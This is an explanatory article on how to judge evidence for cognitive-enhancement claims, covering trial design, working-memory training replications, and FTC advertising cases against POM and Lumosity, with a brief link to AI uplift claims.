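# Evidence standards for cognitive-enhancement claims and for AI capability claims

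## What it takes to show that something improves performance

Cognitive enhancement is the attempt to improve memory, attention, reasoning or another mental ability, usually in healthy people. Companies have sold many products for this purpose, including computer games that exercise particular mental skills ("brain training"), headsets that pass a weak electric current through the scalp, and dietary supplements. In the 2020s, a much larger industry began making similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, program, tutor and answer questions for their users. Buyers, regulators and outside researchers have to decide whether the evidence supports each industry's claims about performance. Psychologists and medical researchers have fairly settled methods for deciding this, and American advertising law relies heavily on them.

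### One invented trial

Suppose a company sells a memory game, and researchers recruit 300 people to find out whether it works. Everyone takes a memory test, and the researchers randomly assign them to three groups of 100. The trained group plays the game for six weeks. The untrained group gets no training. The active control group plays another computer game that looks just as much like a memory exercise but lacks the feature that the company credits with the benefit. At the end, everyone takes the test again. The trained group has gained 8 points on average, the untrained group 6, and the active control group 7.

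The company could truthfully advertise a gain of 8 points, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that figure. The buyer wants to know how much higher the trained people scored than they would have without the game. Nobody can observe that second score, the *counterfactual*, so researchers estimate it from a control group. This comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with. If people had chosen their own group, the most motivated might have picked the game, and researchers could have mistaken the effect of their motivation for an effect of the game (a *selection effect*). A *randomized controlled trial* removes that problem on average, even for traits nobody thought to measure, by assigning people to groups at random.

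The untrained group gained its 6 points just from taking the test twice. Psychologists call this a *practice effect*. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review of test construction, puts the average gain from repeating an identical test at 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread, and on an IQ-style scale it is 15 points, so 0.4 standard deviations is 6 points. Switching to an alternate version of the test cuts the gain to 0.22 or 0.23, though hardly at all if the new questions differ only superficially from the old ones. Some of the gain remains even when the tests are several years apart. Without a control group, researchers include all of the practice effect in the benefit they report.

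The untrained group is a *passive control*. It controls for practice but not for *expectation effects*, in which people who think they are getting a treatment that works try harder on the second test or notice improvements that are not there. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (Masurovsky, 2020) describes an experiment that recruited people with two different notices. One offered "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement", and the other invited people to take part in a study. After training, the people who had answered the first notice did better on tests of cognition, although the two groups matched in intelligence and had performed equally well on the training tasks. Selection may explain this as well as expectation does, since believers presumably answered the first notice, and either would be a problem for a trial that recruits only believers.

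An *active control* is meant to create the same expectations of improvement as the real treatment. Ideally it differs in a single ingredient, as when one research team compared a game that trained multitasking with a version of the same game that set one task at a time. More often researchers use something of similar form, such as a computerized card game as the control for a computerized dice game. Of the 19 trials of computer training in healthy older adults that Masurovsky reviewed, 10 had only a passive control, and only 4 measured what participants expected. Even an active control can be inadequate, because people may expect less of it than of the real treatment. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* raises this concern about exercise research. *Perceptions of Brain Training* suggests a partial remedy, which is to survey the public beforehand and choose a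 control activity from which people expect about as much improvement.

In the invented trial, the active control group gained one point more than the untrained group, so belief, effort or mere activity can account for one point of the trained group's lead. One point remains for the special feature of the game. Whether even that point is real depends on how much scores bounce around. If the standard deviation is 15 points, both for scores and for gains, the three possible comparisons come out like this:

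| Comparison | Difference | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group, after versus before | 8 points | 0.53 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| Trained versus untrained | 2 points | 0.13 | −2.2 to 6.2 |
| Trained versus active control | 1 point | 0.07 | −3.2 to 5.2 |

The *effect size* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which lets readers compare studies that used different tests. The *confidence interval* is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For two groups of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 95% interval extends about 4.2 points either side of the observed difference (1.96 × 15 × √(1/100 + 1/100)). The only comparison in the trial that looks impressive answers the wrong question. On the comparison that matters, the trial cannot rule out either no effect from the game or a benefit of 5 points. The researchers would need about 1,730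 people in each group for the interval around an observed one-point difference to exclude zero. Small trials of small effects are therefore weak evidence either way, and a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there is no difference.

### Which test, and who chose it when

If the memory test closely resembles the brain-training game, a gain on it is *near transfer*. If the test measures memory broadly, another ability, or success in daily life, a gain is *far transfer*. Customers mostly pay for far transfer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Brain-Training Claims Not Backed by Science, Report Shows*, a 2016 review of the brain-training literature by Daniel Simons and colleagues concluded that people get better at the tasks they practise, but that there is no compelling evidence of broader benefits.

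The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, describes a hypothetical case in its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022. A company advertises brain-training software as clinically proven to improve memory and shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys. The company has a controlled trial that found significant gains on three laboratory tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information such as numbers for a short time. The trial does not support the advertisement because forgetting one's keys is a failure of a different type of memory, which the trial did not test.

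Researchers can also go wrong by measuring many things and reporting the one that worked. In another of the FTC's examples, the maker of a home brain-stimulation device for depression runs a randomized, double-blind trial with eight measures of symptoms, and the device beats the control on one. If the eight measures were independent, a useless device would still show at least one "significant" difference, in either direction, about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). The usual protection is to choose one measure, the *primary outcome*, before the trial starts, judge the trial by it, and correct the statistics for any others.

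### What American law asks of an advertiser

The modern rule dates from July 1972, when the FTC decided a case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer sunburn remedy. Pfizer had advertised the product's anesthetic effect without first testing that effect on people. The FTC announced that an advertiser breaks the law by making a factual claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim later turns out to be true. It then dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, so no court tested the doctrine at the time. Cas Hobbs, a lawyer who helped draft the opinion, remembers it as a lasting shift of the burden of proof onto advertisers. Some lawyers disliked it for that reason. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, argued that Congress had expected an advertisement's legality to depend on whether it was true.

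Despite the objection, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed the rule in a policy statement, and Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's handbook, still gives clients the same advice. The evidence must come before the claim, so a company breaks the law if it runs its first good trial only after the campaign. The FTC may, however, consider the later evidence when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek.

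To apply the rule, the FTC first works out what the advertisement claims. It looks at the net impression on reasonable consumers, pictures and product name included, and it holds the advertiser to implied claims as firmly as to express ones. A misreading by a significant minority is enough, and the Commission has accepted figures from 10% to 22% as significant. Then it asks how much evidence such a claim needs. The Pfizer decision set out the factors:

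- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- the cost or difficulty of getting the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field would think reasonable

Most of these factors favor requiring strong evidence for the invented memory game. Buyers cannot check the benefit for themselves, because practice and hope would make nearly anyone feel sharper, and the FTC holds claims that buyers cannot check to a higher standard. A trial is feasible, and psychologists would expect one. A false claim would do less harm than a false claim about a cancer remedy, but people would waste money and perhaps put off something more useful.

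An advertiser who mentions evidence has more to prove. *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit about pomegranate juice, explains the distinction. "This game improves memory" is an *efficacy claim*, and the factors above decide how much support it needs. "Studies show that this game improves memory" is an *establishment claim*, because it implies that science has settled the matter. An advertiser that describes a particular kind of proof must have that proof. One that only says "medically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists. Weak hedges don't help much. The makers of POM juice had called their studies "promising", "initial" and "preliminary", but the FTC decided, and the court agreed, that the ads still gave an overall impression of proof.

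Health claims must be supported by *competent and reliable scientific evidence*. The 2022 guidance defines this as research that experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate, and that is sufficient in quality and quantity when weighed against everything else known on the question. The FTC's staff write that claims of health benefits will generally need randomized controlled trials in humans. They also ask for a control group, preferably with a sham treatment; blinding of participants and researchers where possible; outcomes fixed in advance; a significant difference *between* groups; and an effect big enough to matter to consumers. The invented trial had much of this, but not all. In one of the guidance's examples, users of a protein shake improved significantly over 90 days, but the control group improved about as much. The staff reject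 this evidence, which has the same flaw as the 8-point claim. They also reject a survey in which 75% of customers noticed a better memory.

The reach of the trial requirement is disputed. The FTC's guidance is staff advice without the force of law, and it accepts good observational studies where trials are not feasible and experts consider such studies an adequate substitute. In *Misguided*, the law firm Kelley Drye objects that the FTC has dropped the flexibility of its 1998 version and now treats trials as the only acceptable evidence. An FTC speaker has since told an industry meeting that not every health claim needs a trial, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023).

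POM and its owners spent more than $35 million on research, and the company advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque based on a study with ten juice drinkers and nine controls. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference from a placebo drink, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure. In a trial on erectile dysfunction, the validated questionnaire showed no significant effect (p = 0.72), while a single unvalidated question came close to significance (p = 0.058). POM publicized the result from the single question. The FTC barred POM from making further disease claims without at least two randomized trials, and POM partly succeeded in challenging the number of trials required.

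The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of deception and the requirement of one trial, but struck down the blanket requirement of two on free-speech grounds. That requirement would have kept the result of a large, excellent trial from consumers even if other research supported it and every expert in the field found it convincing. The FTC's own experts had testified that heart-disease claims needed two trials but that one could be enough for the other two conditions. The FTC can still require two trials where it can justify them.

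POM had also complained that trials were too expensive. The court answered that the company could have made a weaker claim and honestly disclosed how limited the research was. The evidence a company needs therefore depends on what it claims about a product. POM needed a randomized trial to claim that its juice "treats heart disease," but the FTC's order did not require one for every general statement about health.

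### Ability, assisted performance and the tool itself

Claims about performance come in three kinds, which sellers and journalists often confuse. For example, the maker of a spelling checker might claim that using it makes people better spellers, that people write with fewer mistakes while using it, or that the software catches 98% of misspelled words.

"Better spellers" is a claim about a person's ability, so researchers have to test it without the checker. They would give one group the checker for some months and another group a comparable activity, then have everyone write unaided. Everything said about the memory-game trial also applies here, including the problem of transfer. A seller who implies that the benefit lasts also needs a follow-up test.

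"Fewer mistakes while using it" is a claim about a *person working with a tool*, so the checker stays on during the test, and it doesn't matter whether the skill lasts without it. Choosing the comparison is hard because few people would otherwise write with no help. They would use a dictionary, a colleague or a rival checker, and the size of the claimed benefit depends on which. Practice can still affect the results if the same people write first without the tool and then with it. Blinding is seldom possible, because writers can see whether they have a checker, so counted errors and measured time are better evidence than users' impressions. When the tool is an AI system, the change in people's performance caused by access to it is called *uplift*.

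"Catches 98%" is a claim about the tool alone. Testing it requires a fair sample of misspellings, similar to those that real writers make, and a count of how many the tool catches, but no control group of people.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Writers may dismiss the checker's correct suggestions or accept its wrong ones, so the finished letter could fall well short of the software's 98%. After relying on the checker for a year, writers may produce cleaner letters but spell worse on their own. The 2022 guidance deals with health products, and its memory examples all concern a person's own ability. The reasonable-basis rule covers objective claims about any product or service, so a seller needs evidence before making any of the three claims. A maker that has only counted the errors its checker catches can advertise the 98%, but it would have to test people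 before claiming cleaner letters or better spellers.

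## Working-memory training and its failed replications

Brain-training companies mostly promise far transfer, and in 2008 the psychologists Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl, John Jonides and Walter Perrig reported what looked like a clear case of it. Young adults who practised a demanding memory exercise called the *dual n-back* then scored higher on a test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without help from earlier knowledge. Many psychologists had thought that little could raise this ability in adults. When other laboratories repeated the training with better control groups, the gain mostly failed to appear, and researchers disputed whether participants' expectations had produced the original result.

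### The exercise and the first result

In the dual n-back, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. A new square and letter follow every three seconds. With *n* set to 2, the player presses one key if the square is where it was two steps earlier, and a different key if the letter is the same as two steps earlier. If the letters run K, R, K, the player presses the letter key at the second K. The player therefore has to remember the last two squares and letters and keep updating them. The program adjusts *n* to keep the exercise hard. In one version, it raises *n* when the player gets more than 90% right in a block of trials and lowers it when the player gets less than 70%.

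People with a large working-memory capacity also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, so Jaeggi's team reasoned that increasing working-memory capacity might raise fluid intelligence. But according to Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, the two abilities share only about half their variance, so training could improve working memory in ways unrelated to intelligence.

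*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) combined four small studies, in which people trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days at about 25 minutes a day. Each trained group had an untrained control group. Before and after, everyone took a matrix test, which involves choosing the piece that completes a pattern of abstract shapes. The trained people improved more than the controls, and the improvement grew with the number of training days. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, a later paper, puts the advantage at 7% of the variance in final scores, equivalent to roughly half a standard deviation.

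"Our brain is more plastic than we might think," Jaeggi said in Medical Xpress' *Plastic brain outsmarts experts* (2008). In the University of Michigan's *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence* (2008), Jaeggi and Buschkuehl suggested uses for the exercise in education. Several commercial programs adopted it, including Lumosity, whose advertising later led to an FTC case.

The rise with practice was the most persuasive part of the result, because hope or repeated testing alone should not produce such a neat pattern. Redick and colleagues showed that the groups had not all been tested the same way. The 8-day group took a different matrix test from the others, and the 19-day group had 20 minutes for its test, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. Looked at separately, two of the four studies found a benefit and two did not. Some groups had only seven or eight people.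 By the formula used for the invented trial, comparing two groups of eight leaves an interval of nearly 15 IQ-style points on either side of the result.

In 2010 Jaeggi's team ran a larger follow-up, with 25 people training on the dual n-back, 21 on a simpler version and 43 untrained controls. Everyone took both matrix tests. The dual n-back group improved much more than the controls on one test (0.98 against 0.10 standard deviations), but the two groups' gains on the other did not differ significantly. Because the controls had again done nothing, the team could not tell whether the memory exercise had helped or whether any demanding, paid-for activity would have done the same.

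### More people and better controls

The British neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues published a far larger trial in 2010, with volunteers from the audience of a television science program. Scientific American's *No gain from brain training* reports that 11,430 people aged 18 to 60 completed it. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem solving, another practised skills that commercial programs train, such as short-term memory and attention, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions online. People improved at the tasks they practised, but Owen said "there were absolutely no transfer effects" to general tests of cognition.

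The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives the group sizes as 4,678, 4,014 and 2,738, which are large enough that chance is not much of a worry. If scores varied as much as in the invented trial, the interval around the difference between the reasoning group and the controls would extend only about 0.7 points either way. However, the groups began at equal size and more of the controls dropped out, so the remaining controls may have been unusually keen, which would hide a benefit of training. Owen's volunteers also did not practise the dual n-back, so someone who believes in that exercise could dismiss the trial.

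Redick's team tested dual n-back training against an active control in a trial published in 2013. They analyzed 73 young adults: 24 did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 did 20 sessions of visual search, and 20 had no training. The visual search group, the active control, looked for a letter F among similar letters in a display that grew as they improved. This task was hard and adaptive like dual n-back, but earlier research had found no link between skill at visual search and working-memory capacity. The researchers did not tell participants that this was a training study. Participants took 17 tests of fluid intelligence, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and mental speed at the start, middle and end of the study. Most abilities were measured with several tests, which matters because someone can get better at one type of puzzle without getting more intelligent.

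Both training groups improved at their own exercise and rated their effort and enjoyment about equally. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on any of the 17 tests. There was also no sign of a benefit that grew with practice.

This trial has flaws too. The team assigned many participants by matching them on earlier scores instead of by chance, and three of the intelligence tests were so short that people scored near the maximum before any training. Its size is a bigger limitation. The researchers calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of medium size or larger. But with 24 people in one group and 29 in the other, the formula gives an interval of about 8 points either side on any single test, so a real gain of 3 or 4 points could have gone unnoticed.

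Other teams, however, got the same result. Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, gave 20 people more dual n-back practice than anyone received in the 2008 study, and compared them with 19 people who practised tracking moving objects and 19 who did nothing. Gains on the trained tasks lasted at least six months but did not carry over to other tests. On one matrix test, the object trackers gained more than the n-back group (1.8 points against 0.4). Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, found no benefit over an active control among 57 people aged 30 to 60. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, found that a different memory exercise improved performance on similar memory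 tasks but did not improve intelligence.

### Why the averages disagree

Most of these trials were too small to be conclusive alone, so researchers turned to *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of many trials into one estimate. Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training in 2015 and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 3 to 4 IQ points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. But in 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme analyzed many kinds of working-memory training and found that far transfer shrank to near zero when trained participants were compared with an active control group.

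Numbers from an earlier meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme make the disagreement easier to understand. As Redick and colleagues report them, training improved performance on other working-memory tasks by 0.79 standard deviations for verbal tasks and 0.52 for spatial ones. That is near transfer, and it is substantial. For reasoning without words, the gains were:

| Comparisons | Number | Average effect |
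|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 0.19 |
| Against untrained controls | 12 | 0.38 |
| Against active controls | 10 | 0.00 |

The effect of 0.19, about 3 IQ points, is an average of two quite different results, and no group of trials in the table found an effect of that size. Researchers will report a gain of almost 6 points if they accept untrained controls and no gain if they insist on active controls.

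The usual explanation is that untrained people lack the hope and attention that the trained group and an active control group both get. The evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The 22 comparisons were not randomly assigned to one type of control or the other, and teams that use an active control group may differ in other ways, such as being more careful or running larger trials. If hope and attention raise scores, active control groups should also improve more than untrained ones. Au, Gibson and colleagues compared the two across many studies in *Quantifying the Difference between Active and Passive Control Groups in Cognitive Interventions* and found no meaningful difference. In Redick's trial, too, the active control group, which practised visual search, did no better than the untrained group. Either the effects of hope and attention are small, or the control activities were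 too dull to produce them.

Some of the advantage in trials with untrained controls may have come from statistical noise. Redick and colleagues point out that two of the early studies with positive results trained groups of four and three people. Small studies produce large effects in both directions by chance. Journals are more likely to publish the positive ones, and pooling the published studies cannot correct for the results left out.

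Readers also need to know how a meta-analysis pooled its studies. In *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco, López-Nicolás and colleagues (2024) examined 97 meta-analyses and warn that meta-analysts have considerable freedom in choosing studies, outcomes and statistics. Those choices can account for all of a 3-point IQ disagreement between two teams. A researcher can at least defend the choice of active controls in advance, because the seller's claim is about the exercise itself.

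### Two flyers

Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues at George Mason University deliberately tried to produce a false training effect in the two-flyer experiment that Masurovsky describes. The suggestive flyer also included the line "numerous studies have shown working memory training can increase fluid intelligence", while the neutral one offered students course credit. Nineteen men and 31 women signed up.

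Everyone then took two intelligence tests, spent one hour on the dual n-back, and took two more tests the next day. The experimenters who ran the sessions did not know which flyer anyone had answered. An hour is too short to have plausibly changed anyone's intelligence, so any improvement would have to come from something else. According to the published summary, reproduced in MindBlog's *Placebo effects in brain training* (2016), people who had answered the suggestive flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while those who had answered the neutral one did not improve.

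Jarrett's *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?* (2016) reports that those who had answered the suggestive flyer also believed more strongly that people can raise their intelligence. The flyer was close to normal practice, since 17 of 19 earlier studies had openly recruited people for brain training, according to BOLD's *Is brain training driven by a placebo effect?*

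Because people chose their own flyer, the experiment could not show that expectation causes better scores. The sample was also small and came from one university.

BrainHQ, a brain-training brand made by Posit Science, has a commercial interest in playing down the finding, but its further objection is partly right. In a randomized trial, the trained participants and the controls all answered the same flyer, so any hopes it raises are present in both groups and cannot explain a difference between them. BrainHQ cites its own IMPACT trial, in which the group that did the company's exercises gained four times as much in memory as the group that watched educational DVDs and took quizzes.

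This reply works only if expectations stay equal after random assignment. They probably don't if the control group gets no training. If the control group gets another activity, their expectations depend on the activity, because people who came for brain training may have expected less from DVDs and quizzes. Foroughi was more cautious than many of the headlines. "Our findings do not invalidate previous work," he says in George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*.

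A later experiment at the same university reused the flyers and got nearly the opposite result. Waltrip (2020), in *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement*, analyzed 168 students who took part online. As before, those who had answered the brain-training flyer believed more strongly that intelligence can change. But their scores fell by 3.3 points between the two tests, compared with 2.0 for the other students, a disadvantage of 0.38 standard deviations. Waltrip changed the procedure by showing everyone a video about placebo effects, and the drop in both groups suggests that many students had got tired or stopped trying. Still, if belief reliably added 5 to 10 IQ points, the brain-training group should have shown some sign of it.

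### Assigning expectations at random

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people's expectations. Parong, Seitz, Jaeggi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, the most elaborate experiment so far. Half the participants trained on an n-back game and half on a trivia game, for twenty 20-minute sessions. Within each half, the researchers told some people that the training would improve their performance and others that it would make it worse. Halfway through, everyone took a test that the researchers had secretly made easier or harder, so that the results would seem to confirm what each person had been told.

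Afterwards, people with positive expectations did better across ten tasks than people with negative expectations (p = 0.044), and the n-back group did better than the trivia group (p = 0.027). The two effects seemed to add together. On this evidence, expectation matters but does not account for the whole effect of training.

Both results are fragile. The researchers counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves the p-values. A conventional test would give about 0.09 and 0.054, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis included 125 of the 193 people who finished. The study had no group with neutral expectations, so the gap could have come from discouraged people doing badly as easily as from hopeful people doing well. The n-back group's advantage was clearest on an untrained version of the n-back, which is near transfer. On the two matrix tests, the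 difference between the training groups was not significant, even with the halved p-values.

The researchers then told everyone the truth, and participants took the tests again about a week later. The overall effect of expectation was no longer significant, but the advantage on the n-back remained.

Gonçalves (2026) lists eight studies with evidence of expectation effects in cognitive training and six without, including one by Vodyanyk and colleagues in 2021. Parong and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement arises because earlier experimenters used weaker methods, which should have weaker effects. Most just told people what to expect, often before a single short session, and compared people given positive expectations with people given neutral ones instead of negative ones. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that expectation effects may be rare in ordinary training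 studies, where nobody rigs a test to change what people expect.

Studies of visual attention have followed much the same pattern as those of intelligence. In 2019 Tiraboschi and colleagues had people play Sudoku after telling some of them about the benefits of video games. Only those who were told this improved on a test of spotting targets across a wide field of view. Joessel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with more people and better blinding, and found no effect. Gonçalves then tested 140 people using a persuasive video and ten minutes of a virtual-reality zombie-shooting game. Among those who had taken the attention test beforehand, the video raised expectations but not scores.

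Expectation may influence self-reports more consistently than test scores. At the end of Redick's trial, 10 of 23 people in the dual n-back group said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with 5 of the 49 others. One reported being better at multitasking, and another said it was easier to memorize orders at work. The dual n-back group was also more likely to say that their memory had improved, but their test scores had improved no more than anyone else's. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* calls this an *illusory placebo effect*, in which people notice the improvement they expected, whether or not a test can detect it. The effect would also give a company sincere testimonials for a product with no measurable benefit.

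## Lumosity and Prevagen before the Federal Trade Commission

Lumosity, the best-known brain-training program of the 2010s, relied heavily on testimonials from satisfied users. Its San Francisco maker, Lumos Labs, featured 160 of them on its website and in other online marketing. In one, a lacrosse goalie credited the games with quicker reactions and better test scores. The FTC accused the company of deceptive advertising in January 2016, and Lumos Labs settled at once. A year later, the FTC and the State of New York sued Quincy Bioscience over a memory supplement called Prevagen. Quincy went to trial, so a jury heard the kind of evidence that the Lumosity settlement had kept out of court. Quincy lost and was still appealing in 2026.

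### What Lumosity promised

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) quotes from 14 pieces of Lumosity marketing. Lumos Labs had sold its games since 2007, for $14.95 a month, $79.95 a year or $299.95 for life, and recommended 10 to 15 minutes of play several days a week. Its commercials ran on 44 television networks. It also bought hundreds of search keywords, including variations on dementia and Alzheimer's disease. In mid-2013 the website reported 35 million users. The Next Web's *Lumosity maker to pay $2m* (2016) reports over 70 million by January 2016, a count that presumably includes people who played for free.

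The company promised better performance at work, at school and in sport. The announcer in a radio advertisement said that most people find their memory declining with age, then added, "But your memory doesn't have to." The website offered special courses for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), post-traumatic stress disorder and brain injuries. On the ADHD page, a college student reported reading almost twice as fast after two weeks of training and hoped eventually to take less medication. If the games did not work, a reader who cut back on medication as well could lose its benefits in addition to the subscription fee.

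Some of Lumosity's marketing cited research that was not about its games. In a 2012 blog post about getting promoted, the company argued that Lumosity improved working memory and attention, and that managers give higher ratings to workers who are good at both. But a correlation between memory and job ratings does not show that raising someone's memory score will raise their rating. In another post, the company described a nine-year study of about 1,000 people, in which those with more mentally stimulating experiences, such as education, were relatively protected against cognitive decline. It called these experiences "brain exercise" and urged readers to exercise their brains now. The protection in that study was associated with years of schooling, which differ greatly from a few minutes of computer games a day.

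The company also cited studies of Lumosity itself. Several were very small, including one of 23 survivors of childhood cancer, one of 18 girls with the genetic disorder Turner syndrome, and one of 16 older people with mild cognitive impairment, who improved on one test of visual attention. A much larger study covered 1,392 students at 43 schools, but its control group continued with ordinary lessons, a weakness it shared with the early working-memory studies.

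### Two open letters and a review

In October 2014, before the FTC acted, the Stanford Center on Longevity and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin published a statement signed by about 70 psychologists and neuroscientists. The signatories objected to the marketing claim that brain games offer a scientifically grounded way to reduce or reverse cognitive decline, because they saw no compelling evidence for it. They also pointed out that doing software drills alone takes time away from exercise, learning a language or seeing other people.

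Within months, 133 scientists and practitioners signed a reply, including Michael Merzenich, a neuroscientist and co-founder of Posit Science, the maker of BrainHQ. They agreed that companies often exaggerated but rejected the claim that there was no compelling evidence. They argued that many controlled trials had shown that some kinds of training improve mental abilities, with benefits that carry over to everyday life.

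Daniel Simons and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement in their 2016 review by reading the studies that the companies and the signers of the reply had cited. This choice favoured the companies, since sellers can be expected to cite their best evidence. The review found extensive evidence that training improved the practised tasks, less evidence that it improved closely related ones, and little evidence that it improved distant tasks or daily life. Many of the studies had serious flaws, and none followed all the practices that the reviewers considered essential, such as using a suitable active control and reporting every outcome in full. The signers of the reply could therefore cite many positive studies, but none that established the benefits customers were paying for.

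### The 2016 complaint and order

The FTC brought five counts against Lumos Labs and its founders, Kunal Sarkar and Michael Scanlon. Three covered the claims about real-world performance, age-related decline and medical conditions. The FTC alleged that these claims "are false or were not substantiated" when the company made them, so it did not have to prove that the games were useless. In the fourth, it alleged that Lumos Labs had falsely claimed scientific proof for many of the benefits.

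The last count was that Lumos Labs had not adequately told readers that it obtained 46 of its 160 testimonials through contests, with prizes that included an iPad, a trip to San Francisco and a lifetime subscription. Even honest testimonials gathered this way are weak evidence, because a contest for success stories attracts only people who have one.

Jessica Rich, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that "Lumosity simply did not have the science to back up its ads." No court decided whether this was true, and Lumos Labs neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

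Under the FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the evidence that the company needs depends on the claim:

| Claim about a product | Evidence the company must have beforehand |
|---|---|
| Improves performance at school, at work or in athletics | Human trials: randomized, adequately controlled, and blinded as far as practicable |
| Delays or protects against age-related decline, including dementia | The same |
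| Reduces impairment caused by a health condition, such as ADHD or stroke | The same |
| Any other benefit, including better performance on everyday tasks | Competent and reliable scientific evidence, which need not be a trial |

The order also forbids the company to misrepresent studies or to claim misleadingly that a benefit is scientifically proven. It does not set a required number of trials, which the FTC had tried to do for POM's pomegranate juice. Oddly, it allows weaker evidence for claims about everyday tasks than for claims about grades or job performance, even though expectations can most easily bias what people report about everyday tasks. The restrictions bind the company and its two founders, and cover any product that any of them sells for improving cognitive ability.

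The court entered a $50 million judgment against Lumos Labs but suspended the rest once the company had paid $2 million. The Los Angeles Times' *If you weren't smart enough to know Lumosity was making bogus claims* (2016) explains that the full amount of such a judgment typically represents the FTC's estimate of consumer harm, and that the agency accepted less because of the company's finances. If Lumos Labs had misstated those finances, the whole sum would have come due. The company also had to email subscribers on automatic renewal and give them a one-step way to cancel.

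### The company's trial and an independent one

Thomas Redick, whose dual n-back trial had found no gain in intelligence, told Fortune for *A crackdown on companies claiming they can improve your brain* (2016) that researchers should use control groups, test people before and after training instead of relying on self-reports, and have outside scientists replicate the result. By then Lumos Labs had reworked its homepage around one study that seemed to come close to meeting these standards.

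*Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training* (Hardy, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared Lumosity with crossword puzzles. Joseph Hardy was the company's vice president of research and development, and Scanlon was a co-author. The researchers randomly assigned 9,919 people aged 18 to 80 to one activity or the other and asked them to do it for about 15 minutes a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. Participants took seven short online tests before and after. The primary outcome was their combined score, scaled like an IQ score.

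The Lumosity group gained 5.2 points and the crossword group 2.1. After adjusting for starting scores, the researchers estimated Lumosity's advantage at 2.8 points, or 0.255 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.198 to 0.312. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 57th. With 4,715 people in the analysis, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

In Hardy's Lumosity trial, nearly half of the people assigned to a group never took the final tests. Participants had an equal chance of being assigned to Lumosity or crosswords, but 2,667 finished in the Lumosity group and only 2,378 in the crossword group, or roughly 54% against 48%. The researchers then excluded 330 crossword finishers who had used Lumosity during the study, though including them did not change the conclusions. Random assignment came after the first tests, so the two groups should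 have started with similar scores. Among those analyzed, however, the crossword group had started 1.5 points ahead, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Hardy's team adjusted for this gap, but the adjustment cannot account for differences in motivation that a first test does not measure.

The two groups probably had unequal expectations as well. The researchers sensibly chose crosswords because many people believe they are good for the brain. But they recruited from Lumosity's own free users, choosing those who had played on at least three days in their first week, and rewarded finishers with six months' membership. Half of these people, who had come for Lumosity, were given crosswords instead. *A Systematic Review of Commercial Cognitive Training Devices* urges caution about the results for this reason. The survey answers also hint that the Lumosity group felt more positive in general, since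 it reported larger improvements than the crossword group in anxiety, bad moods and unexplained sadness as well as in concentration.

The results fit the advertising poorly. The largest single-test gain (0.249 standard deviations) was in speeded arithmetic, and mental calculation was one of the skills users could ask the program to train. The gain was 0.111 on the matrix test, the one most like the intelligence tests in the working-memory studies. Lumosity's website had invited customers to train at "remembering names after the first introduction," but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported doing so (p = 0.07). The trial did not measure grades, job performance or risk of dementia. It was also published in September 2015, years after most of the advertisements, although the law requires advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim.

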